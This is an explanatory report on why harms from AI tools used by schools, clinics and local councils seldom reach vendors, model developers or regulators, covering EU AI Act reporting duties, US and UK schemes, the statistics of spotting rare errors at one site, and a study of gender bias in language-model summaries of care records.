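# Why harms from AI used by schools, clinics, councils and other low-resource deployers rarely reach regulators or developers

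## The route from a small deployer to a developer or regulator

AI incident reporting means telling a body that can act about a harm that an AI system caused or nearly caused. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had reporting systems for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and public databases of AI failures draw mostly on the news. Problems with an AI tool at a school, small clinic or local council rarely make the news, so whether anyone outside learns of them depends on people inside reporting them, and then on companies and authorities passing the reports on.

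### Who is involved

A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in professional work. The provider, or vendor, is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider often pays another company, the model developer, for access to a general-purpose AI model that the developer trained. Such a model, for instance a large language model, can do many kinds of task in many products. One company can be both provider and model developer, as OpenAI is when it trains models and sells ChatGPT.

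A low-resource deployer has no staff of its own for evaluating AI, handling AI incidents or negotiating with vendors, so even a county council with thousands of employees can be one. *Lack of staff and funding hinder AI progress* (Ames, 2025) reports on a County Councils Network survey of its members, which are some of the largest councils in England. In the survey, 85% of respondents said they used AI, and 93% of county and unitary councils called staff capacity a barrier to introducing or expanding its use. For *AI in Local Government* (2026), Fenning interviewed 35 people from 22 organisations in and around British local government. One said a council usually has "one or two" people who know programming languages or AI. Another, in central London, said the public sector could not match what Google, Amazon and IBM pay nearby. If a council's one or two specialists spend their time introducing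 AI tools, nobody is left to investigate the tools that go wrong.

In *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025*, Blaha, Shorr and colleagues (2025) scored 208 councils, mainly from public documents, and found that larger councils generally scored higher. But several small councils did much better than their size would predict and some well-resourced ones did worse, so the researchers concluded that size alone is not a reliable guide to readiness.

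Some councils struggle to understand and evaluate the AI products they buy from vendors. In the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey of English councils, 61% of respondents that bought AI from outside suppliers, or were about to, said that understanding how AI is built into a product was a moderate or great barrier, and 58% said the same of evaluating the products on offer. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against treating the results as the view of all of them. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) reports that a lack of skills to procure, use and govern AI tools was among the common themes when a UK government team held drop-in sessions with 60 councils in April 2026. Both sources are about adopting AI and bear on incidents only by inference, since a council that struggles to evaluate a product before buying it will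 probably struggle to investigate it afterwards.

"Low-resource" here describes the organisation, not the country. A village surgery in Switzerland may have nobody who can assess an AI tool, while a hospital group in Lagos may employ a data team. National wealth does not determine reporting duties either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, including Switzerland, Canada and Taiwan as well as Nigeria and Peru. Low-resource deployers in low-resource countries are probably in the worst position. According to the same study, the jurisdictions least equipped to collect reports and find patterns in them are also the ones where a failure is hardest to absorb.

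### A council and its note-taking tool

Suppose a social worker visits a mother at home and, with her consent, records the conversation using a note-taking product that the council bought from a small vendor. The vendor's software transcribes the conversation and sends the transcript, along with the vendor's own instructions, to another company's language model. The model returns a summary, which the social worker checks and saves to the case file. One sentence in the summary states that the mother has had thoughts of suicide, although she never said so.

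The case is hypothetical but draws on real examples. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with social workers and the people who buy and evaluate these tools in 17 local authorities. The social workers had caught errors ranging from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal ideation. The tools draw on general-purpose models, and 85 authorities were using the same product in 2025. A council may also have several suppliers at once. Suffolk County Council said in response to a freedom of information request that it was piloting two companies' note-taking products in social services, while Microsoft's Copilot was available to staff for general use.

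The false sentence may have come from a speech recognition error. The vendor may instead have instructed the model to list risks, which led it to supply one, or the model may have invented the sentence without any such instruction. Whichever happened, a person read the summary and let it through. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed cases in a public incident database and warned that focusing on models alone could neglect harms that arise when an organisation fits AI into its work or when human oversight fails.

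No single party has enough information to sort this out. The social worker knows what the mother said but probably cannot see the vendor's instructions to the model. The vendor knows those instructions and which model it called, but was not in the room. The model developer may have noticed similar fabrications in other customers' products, or may have no access to the text at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the signs of an AI incident are scattered across organisations and that no one actor can see them all.

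### The stages of the route

For the false sentence to do anyone else some good, a report of it has to get through six stages.

1. Someone notices the harm. The social worker rereads the summary, or the mother asks for her file and finds the sentence.
2. That person ties it to the tool, and not to a colleague's slip or a remark somebody misheard.
3. They tell a manager, when they could have deleted the line and gone on to the next visit.
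4. The council tells the vendor, an authority, or both.
5. The vendor investigates, finds that the fault lies at least partly in the language model, and passes the report to the model developer.
6. The developer or the authority puts the report beside others like it and recognises a pattern.

Each stage depends on the one before, so a report that stops at the second leaves no trace at the fifth.

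The mother can also go straight to a regulator or a newspaper, and a social worker can click a feedback button that goes directly to the vendor. Vendors and developers also run automated checks on their systems' output, which don't require anyone to report a problem. But the checks that Sidhu and colleagues describe screen for harmful or policy-violating content, and a calm, grammatical sentence about a client's state of mind might not trigger one. Even in cloud services for generative AI, where automated monitoring is routine, people raised 38.3% of the incidents in one analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The share that depends on a person noticing is presumably higher in a social work office.

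The sixth stage is easy to overlook because nobody in the council takes part in it. If ten of 85 councils each found one invented sentence in a year, each would see an isolated error, and only someone with all ten reports could recognise a fault. The vendor might have all the reports for its own product. If three vendors' products use the same model, only the developer or an authority that pools reports across companies could see the pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found no reporting duty that requires such pooling in any of its twenty jurisdictions. Each duty obliges one actor to report on what it controls.

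### Two destinations

A model developer can change the model, and if the change works, it helps every product that runs on the new version, including those in councils that never noticed a problem. The developer can do little about a vendor's badly written instructions or a team whose members have two minutes to check each summary. Where the law allows, a regulator can compel a company to correct a product or take it off the market, even if the company doesn't agree that anything is wrong.

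These two kinds of remedy call for different kinds of report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and distinguished two aims: learning from failures and holding someone accountable for them. They found that few systems pursue both, because the aims call for conflicting designs. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to a body that can fine them. American aviation gets around this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers this scheme as an example for AI.

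Parker found that social workers take full responsibility for what the transcription tools produce, and that some spend minutes checking a transcript while others spend hours. A social worker who reports the invented sentence after saving it to the file also admits to missing it. Telling the vendor informally is easier than notifying an authority, and the vendor may then fix the product without any regulator learning that it was faulty. If the mother instead complains to the data protection authority, it may treat the matter as the council's inaccurate record, and the model developer may never learn that its model was involved.

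### Incidents, near misses, complaints and support requests

What people call an event affects where they send it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has a definition that other reporting proposals have built on. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four kinds of harm:

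- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls the same chain of events an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of these harms. It has no separate category for a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim treat near misses as a separate category and count them as incidents, alongside events that did harm. The EU AI Act's "serious incident", which triggers its reporting duties, is narrower and requires harm to have happened.

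A complaint is an affected person's statement that they are unhappy with how an organisation treated them, usually with a request to put it right. A support request is a user's message to a vendor that something does not work. Either can concern a minor or a serious event.

The invented sentence could be a near miss, an incident, a complaint or a support request. If the social worker deletes it, it is a near miss, as were the false reports of suicidal ideation that Parker's interviewees caught in time. If it stays in the file and influences a decision about whether the mother's children may live with her, it is arguably an incident under the OECD's definition, because it indirectly harmed her family life. If the mother finds it and writes to the council, it becomes a complaint, which may go to a team that has never heard of the note-taking tool. If the social worker emails the vendor to say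 that summaries "keep adding things", it becomes a support request, which a helpdesk can close with advice to check the output carefully. Sidhu and colleagues draw a similar line between informal reports, such as bug reports, and the formal incident reports that regulations require. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

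### The missing measurements

There appears to be no published figure for how many AI failures small deployers notice, how many they report, or how many of those reports reach a model developer. Most research on AI incidents uses public databases, which are compiled mostly from news coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children but did not record who the deployer was or how the incident was reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. It identifies deployers, but its sample covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator, and its main analysis leaves out the makers of underlying models. Neither study was designed to trace reports, so neither can show whether a report from a small deployer such as a clinic reached a developer or regulator.

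A small number of recorded incidents is therefore hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that any raw count combines how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Ten reports in a year could mean ten harms, all reported, or a thousand harms, of which people reported one in a hundred. An analyst needs figures on use to separate these possibilities, and for most kinds of AI harm these either do not exist or are not public. Where the evidence cannot support even an order-of-magnitude estimate, Mengesha and colleagues recommend declining to give one, and they count that as a finding. They list treating sparse data as an absence of harm among the basic errors in interpreting incident counts.

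Researchers have measured under-reporting better for medicines, medical devices, hospitals, workplaces and cyber security than for AI, because they have had longer to compare what happened with what people reported. Applying their results to a council's AI note-taking tool is an inference, and it is stronger for shared causes, such as a busy person's reluctance to fill in a form, than for exact rates.

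## What the law requires small deployers and their vendors to report

As of December 2026, few small deployers have a legal duty to report harm from AI as such, so some harms may never be reported. The European Union's AI Act contains a detailed reporting duty, but the part that binds deployers starts in December 2027 at the earliest and covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on older schemes for medical devices, personal data and child protection, which cover some harms from AI though they weren't designed to. No deployer has yet had to follow the EU's rules, so any account of how they will work in a school or clinic is an inference from legal texts.

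The council that used the note-taking tool was English, so EU law would not bind it. The same home visit in a Spanish or Irish town would show how the Act would apply to the invented sentence about suicide.

### The harms that count

The EU's reporting duties depend on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), which the law firm behind Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its marked-up text of the Act, applies the term when an incident or malfunction involving an AI system causes one of four harms, even indirectly:

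- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The line on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious". Read literally, it could cover the invented sentence, because EU law requires personal data to be accurate and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission takes a much narrower view. Vendors would have to report an infringement only if it interfered significantly, and "on a large scale", with Charter rights, because authorities would otherwise receive information that called for no action. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that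 excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people in certain neighbourhoods.

That filter makes sense for an authority with a small staff, but it works badly for a council that can see only its own files. One false sentence about one mother is not large-scale, so the council could correctly conclude that it has no serious incident to report. If every other council with a similar error did the same, the authority would receive no reports even though they had all followed the guidance.

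The Commission's draft interprets causation more broadly. It applies a "but for" test, under which the AI system caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without the incident or malfunction. A human decision between the malfunction and the harm does not rule out causation. For example, if an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis as a result, the patient's injury counts as indirect harm from the system.

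But the same draft excludes incidents that arise from unexpected use or "unexpected errors" by users. If a vendor's instructions tell social workers to check every summary, the vendor might call it an unexpected error when one of them misses a false sentence. The council could answer that a tired person can be expected to miss one line in a long summary. The draft does not settle who would be right, and the vendor gets to make its argument first because it decides whether to file a report.

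### What a deployer must do

Article 26(5), quoted in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it according to the vendor's instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the vendor. Two stricter duties apply when something looks wrong.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when people use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay". It must also stop using the system. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed yet, so they are the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to report near misses. But having to stop using a system can give a deployer some reason to avoid concluding that it is unsafe. For example, a school that reaches that conclusion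 about its marking software in exam season has to find teachers to mark the papers.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the relevant authorities. An importer is an EU company that brings in a system carrying a foreign company's name, and a distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes the system available. A small clinic might therefore have to report the same incident to an American vendor, a Dutch importer, a local reseller and a national authority. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

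When the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73, which sets out the provider's reporting duty, applies to the deployer "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). The draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. It leaves the rest of its list of such situations blank and does not address whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer.

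The deployer's duties at that point are also unclear. According to the Commission's draft, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer, including investigating the incident, assessing the risk and taking corrective action. A school cannot correct software that runs on someone else's servers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reads the rule more narrowly. Its non-binding guide *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) makes the deployer responsible for the notification and does not mention a technical investigation. That reading fits the words "with the necessary changes" better, and a small deployer could comply with it.

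Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under their control. Some harms go unnoticed for longer. A pupil whom a system placed in the wrong course in September may not find out until the following summer, and the school may lawfully have deleted the logs by then.

### What the vendor must do

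Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from use, including from deployers, so that they can correct problems. The Act originally required the Commission to set a mandatory template for the monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission told member states that companies had asked for flexibility and did not want a prescriptive plan, according to a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). A vendor will thus have wide freedom over how it gathers information from its customers, and could phone every school each term or count helpdesk tickets.

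Serious incidents go to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the vendor must report no later than:

- 2 days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states;
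- 10 days after becoming aware of an incident in which someone died;
- 15 days after becoming aware of any other serious incident.

These are outer limits. The vendor must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough. For example, a vendor might learn on 1 March that its marking software has been failing pupils of one ethnic group in dozens of schools in one country, and find on 4 March that the software is the likely cause. It must then report on 4 March rather than wait until 16 March. If it needs more time to investigate, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

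The causal trigger means vendors do not have to report every coincidence, but it also leaves the first judgment about cause to the company with the most to lose from finding that its system was responsible. If the vendor decides that its system probably did not cause the harm, it files nothing, and the authority has no vendor report to question. The only check on this within the reporting duties is the deployer's separate message to the authority, and a deployer with no AI specialist will often be unable to contradict the vendor. Article 73 also does not define when a vendor "becomes aware" of an incident, and a clinic's email could sit in a support queue for a week before anyone who can act on it opens it.

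After reporting, the vendor must investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could spoil the evidence, which constrains vendors of cloud products with weekly updates. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission.

When one company or corporate group made both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, the vendor reports instead to the AI Office, the European Commission's own supervisory body, with some exceptions, including medical devices. The European Union's amending regulation requires the AI Office to pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a chatbot from such a company harms a pupil in Portugal and the company's European base is in Ireland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority. The Portuguese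 authority might depend on the school to learn of the harm.

Article 73 does not require a vendor to report serious incidents to the company whose model it uses. Developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but they can report only the ones they know about.

### AI medical devices

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment is usually a medical device in EU law, and device manufacturers must already report serious incidents under the device regulations. To avoid two reports of the same injury, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits reports about such products to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. These reports go to an authority chosen by each member state.

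If a tool that examines photographs of moles misses a melanoma and the patient becomes seriously ill, the manufacturer has to report it under device law. If the tool misses melanomas far more often on dark skin, that may also be discrimination, and the manufacturer would then have to report the same fault again under the AI Act, in a separate system. The clinic would have seen only one missed melanoma, so it could not tell whether the second report was needed.

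The limit in Article 73(10) applies to the vendor's notification, and Article 26(5) has no matching limit for deployers. So a clinic still seems required to tell the vendor when a high-risk device injures a patient, which triggers the report required under device law. It is less clear whether the clinic must also tell an AI Act authority.

This division may not last. According to the Council of the EU's document, the Commission was separately proposing in January 2026 to move medical devices to the part of the Act where sectoral law replaces almost all of the Act's requirements. The regulation of July 2026 moved machinery there but not medical devices.

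### When the duties start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections cover how systems are classified as high-risk and include the deployer's duties in Article 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment and access to public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

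The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. Read literally, this means vendors have had to report serious incidents since August 2026, more than a year before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. This reading follows the general rule stated in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law-firm briefing, that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus had postponed them.

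Public bodies have not treated the duty to report serious incidents as already in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as those that authorities enforce from August 2026. It puts the high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028 and does not mention incident reports. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, states that the serious-incident duty itself will apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

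The Act's wording supports the later dates. Article 73 binds providers of "high-risk AI systems", and the article that creates that category does not yet apply. Under Article 111(2), the Act also applies to a high-risk system already on the market before Chapter III's start date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every high-risk system in use today falls into that group, so Article 73 would apply to almost nothing even if it were formally in force. For machinery, the Omnibus also treats the reporting duty as part of the high-risk package. It requires equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 for August 2028, explicitly to match the start of the high-risk rules.

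Article 111(2) will continue to exempt some newly sold systems after 2027. According to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption attaches to the "type and model" of a system, so if the vendor lawfully sold one unit before the start date, later units of the same design are exempt too. A private clinic could buy a tool in 2029 whose first customer signed up in 2027 and have no duty under the AI Act to report its failures. For frequently updated software, the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change of design. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one might or might not count.

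Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A council's older benefits software will come under the reporting duty then, but the same vendor's product for private landlords might never do so.

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not open its consultation on a draft and a reporting template until 26 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, records that the final version had still not come out. The 24-hour rule and the "large scale" filter are therefore still proposals that the Commission could change. Until the high-risk rules begin, European deployers' duties under the Act, such as supporting their staff's AI literacy, do not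 include reporting harm.

### Everyday tools outside the high-risk category

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval before sale, or if the vendor intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

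Many of the tools that small deployers use every day seem to fall outside both routes:

- **Lesson-planning chatbots.** Annex III's education entries cover deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and catching cheats during tests. Writing a worksheet is none of these. Marking it would be.
- **Detectors of AI-written homework.** The entry on cheating refers to behaviour during tests, so a tool for homework appears to be outside it, even though a false accusation can do a pupil lasting damage. If the vendor intends the result to feed into grades, the answer probably changes.
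- **Dictation and letter-writing tools in clinics.** Annex III does not list them, and plain transcription is unlikely to be a medical device. A tool that also suggests diagnoses may be one, but is high-risk by that route only if device law requires an outside body to assess it.
- **Appointment chatbots.** They are outside unless they triage emergency patients, which Annex III does cover.
- **Note-taking tools in social work.** Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. Summarising a conversation does not do that, and if an authority thought it came close, the vendor could argue that the tool only prepares material for a human decision.
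- **Council website assistants and translation tools.** Answering questions about bin collections or translating a letter is not an Annex III use. An assistant generally has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, but that is a transparency rule and carries no duty to report harm.

The EU AI Act probably doesn't class the tool as high-risk, so neither the vendor nor the town has to report the invented sentence under Article 73 or Article 26.

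These classifications are not certain. The Commission published draft guidelines on them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Latvijas Banka says the draft interprets the Article 6(3) exception and gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. According to the Council of the EU's document, the Commission had earlier told member states that the guidelines would address what counts as a "preparatory task". The classification of the social worker's tool depends on this point. The final guidelines could bring some of the tools in this list into the high-risk category.

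For now the vendor makes the first assessment. It must document its reasons for relying on the exception, and authorities can ask to see them. Classification also depends heavily on the vendor's stated purpose, so a tool sold for drafting emails stays outside the category even if half its customers use it to rank job applicants. Staff who use a tool this way may change their employer's legal role, which is part of the problem of unapproved use.

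The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. Under the amended Article 6 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### The United States

No general federal law requires American schools, clinics or local governments to report harm from AI. For clinics, the closest equivalent is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rule on medical devices, which predates modern AI and applies to software only if it is legally a device.

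The rule requires reports from "device user facilities", meaning hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centres, and outpatient diagnostic and treatment facilities. A facility must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary.

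The definitions in section 803.3 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations exempt physicians' offices, including group practices and the offices of dentists and nurse practitioners, from that duty. They also exempt school nurse offices. The exemption depends on the type of facility, not its size, so a large group practice can be exempt while a small nursing home is not. An AI tool that reads retinal photographs could miss the same disease in a hospital and in an optometrist's office, and only the hospital would have to report the resulting injury.

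For small clinics, the American system relies on voluntary reporting. An exempt clinic can report to the FDA itself or tell the manufacturer, which must generally report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning of them, regardless of who told it.

Colorado took a broader approach in 2024, when its legislature passed a law on high-risk AI that addressed one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination. As passed, the law required a deployer that discovered such discrimination to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees still had to give this notice, but on certain conditions they could skip the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the public statement about their systems. A duty to report discrimination achieves little if the same law excuses deployers from most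 of the work that would help them discover it.

Colorado legislators moved the effective date of the state's 2024 law from February to June 2026 and then took up a replacement. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a state might treat small deployers than of what a Colorado school must do now.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no counterpart to Articles 26 and 73 of the EU AI Act. Whether a harm from AI must be reported there depends on which older reporting scheme, if any, covers its consequences.

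Doctors, nurses and patients can report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices, including software and AI that qualify as devices, through the Yellow Card scheme run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Reporting is voluntary for them, but manufacturers must report serious incidents with devices to the MHRA. A clinic's general-purpose chatbot is normally not a device, so if it invents a drug dose, no manufacturer has a duty to report the error under the scheme.

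Data protection law contains a firmer obligation. An organisation must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the organisation's vendor discovers the breach, the vendor must tell the organisation without undue delay. The EU has the same rules. A breach here means a security breach that leads to data being lost, altered, disclosed or accessed by the wrong people. If the note-taking tool sent a mother's transcript to another family, the council would probably have to report it. If the tool worked as designed but wrote something false about her, the 72-hour duty would probably not apply, though she could complain and ask the council to correct her record.

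Under statutory safeguarding guidance, school staff in England are expected to take any concern about a child to the school's designated safeguarding lead, who refers serious cases to the council's children's services. If a homework chatbot encouraged a pupil to harm herself, this route should get her help quickly. But it is designed to protect the individual child, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the vendor or a regulator of AI products. Councils must also notify a national panel when a child dies or is seriously harmed and they know or suspect abuse or neglect. A panel reviewing such a case could find that a false AI summary had misled a social worker, but only if someone thought to check how the summary was produced.

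### Who must tell whom

The EU column describes what the law requires once the high-risk rules apply, for tools not covered by an exemption for older systems. The US and UK columns describe general duties, most of which were not written for AI.

| Deployer and tool | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| School: exam-marking software | Serious incident: school tells the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Vendor reports to the authority. | No general federal duty. | No AI duty. Security breach of personal data: school tells the data protection regulator. |
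| School: homework or lesson-planning chatbot | No AI Act duty to report harm. | No general federal duty. School nurse offices are exempt from device reporting. | England: staff tell the safeguarding lead about a child at risk, who refers serious cases to the council. Nobody has to tell the vendor. |
| Clinic: diagnostic AI that is a high-risk medical device | Clinic tells the vendor. Vendor reports injuries under device law, and rights breaches under the AI Act. | Physician's office: no duty. Outpatient diagnostic facility: deaths to the FDA and manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer. | Staff may use Yellow Card. Manufacturer must report serious incidents to the MHRA. |
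| Council: note-taking tool in social work | Probably no AI Act duty. Security breach of personal data: council tells the data protection authority. | No general federal duty. | Security breach of personal data: council tells the regulator. A false sentence alone: probably nobody. |
| Council: software that assesses eligibility for benefits | Serious incident: council tells the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Older systems come in by August 2030. | No general federal duty. State law may differ. | No AI duty. Affected people can complain or appeal. |

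## Recognising a harm and tying it to the AI tool

The EU requires deployers to report a serious incident only once they have identified one. A small deployer may never do so, even with careful staff, because it sees too few cases to recognise a pattern and because a person has usually signed the text that contains the error. Most of the evidence on this stage of reporting comes from studies of AI tools, so it relies less on inference from other fields.

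### Rare harms at a single site

Suppose each use of a tool has the same small chance, p, of causing a harm, and one use has no effect on the next. A single use is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all of n uses are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a site sees at least one harm in n uses is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A hypothetical tool drafts letters for clinics and, once in 2,000 letters, gives a wrong drug dose that harms a patient. Each clinic uses it for 300 letters a year. With p = 0.0005 and n = 300, the formula gives 0.139, so about 14% of clinics have at least one patient harmed this way in a year. Staff at the other 86% could honestly tell a colleague that the tool works well.

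The chance of exactly one harm is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which comes to 0.129. Among 1,000 such clinics, the expected result is:

| Harms at the clinic in a year | Number of clinics |
|---|---|
| None | 861 |
| Exactly one | 129 |
| Two or more | 10 |

The tool harms about 150 patients across 300,000 letters, which would alarm anyone who saw all the letters together. But 129 of the 139 clinics where harm occurs see only one case, and a single wrong dose looks like a mistake by whoever signed the letter.

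Waiting for more cases helps very little, because a clinic would need about 6,000 letters, or 20 years at this pace, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harm. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. The statistical "rule of three" is that after n uses without a harm, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 300 letters, that limit is 1 in 100, 20 times the real rate in this example.

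The example also assumes that nobody made such mistakes before the tool arrived. Suppose instead that doctors already got the dose wrong in 1 of 2,000 letters and the tool doubles that rate. The clinic's expected number of errors then rises from 0.15 to 0.3 a year. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, the clinic would need about 47,000 letters from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

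Real errors probably cluster more than this. In a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*, the researcher Oliver Bruff pointed to academic evidence that transcription tools can perform worse for people with some accents or speech impediments, or whose first language is not English. A clinic with many such patients might see several errors in a month and so be more likely to suspect the tool than the formula implies, while a clinic with few would have even less reason to suspect it.

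### Bias that looks normal in each case

Biased text can be hard to recognise because it may contain no false statement to check against the facts. Parker makes this point about social workers' note-taking tools, where a mild but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy.

The clearest demonstration is a London School of Economics study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). It used social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs, recorded by a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected 617 descriptions that would still make sense if the person's gender changed, excluding, for example, those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. A language model then produced a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender, so that Mrs Smith, for example, became Mr Smith.

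Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Since the two versions of a description contained the same facts, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. The older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. These are some of the word counts from Gemma's summaries:

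| Words in the summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

"Despite" is in the list because Gemma more often described women as coping well despite their impairments.

Gemma produced 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the gap in physical health terms amounts to one term fewer in every five or six summaries of a woman, which nobody would notice while reading. Some individual pairs differed more. In one, the man's summary said he had gone to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". A social worker who read only the woman's summary would find nothing to correct, because it is true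 and the man's version exists only in the experiment.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses. A search for 54 medical terms across all four models' summaries found 18 cases where a term appeared in the summary but not in the original text, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. The gender differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out of women's summaries, and a check for false statements would not have found them.

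Councils allocate care according to need, so a milder description could delay or reduce the help a person gets. Rickman did not measure care decisions, and thought that meeting the person would correct some, but probably not all, of the false impression.

A council would struggle to detect this from its own files. The word "complex" appeared about 4.5 times per 100 Gemma summaries of men and 2.8 times per 100 summaries of women. If each use came from a different summary, a council would need about 2,000 summaries of men and 2,000 of women for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even then, it could not tell whether the tool was biased or the men really had more complicated needs. To find out, it would have to create matched pairs, as Rickman did.

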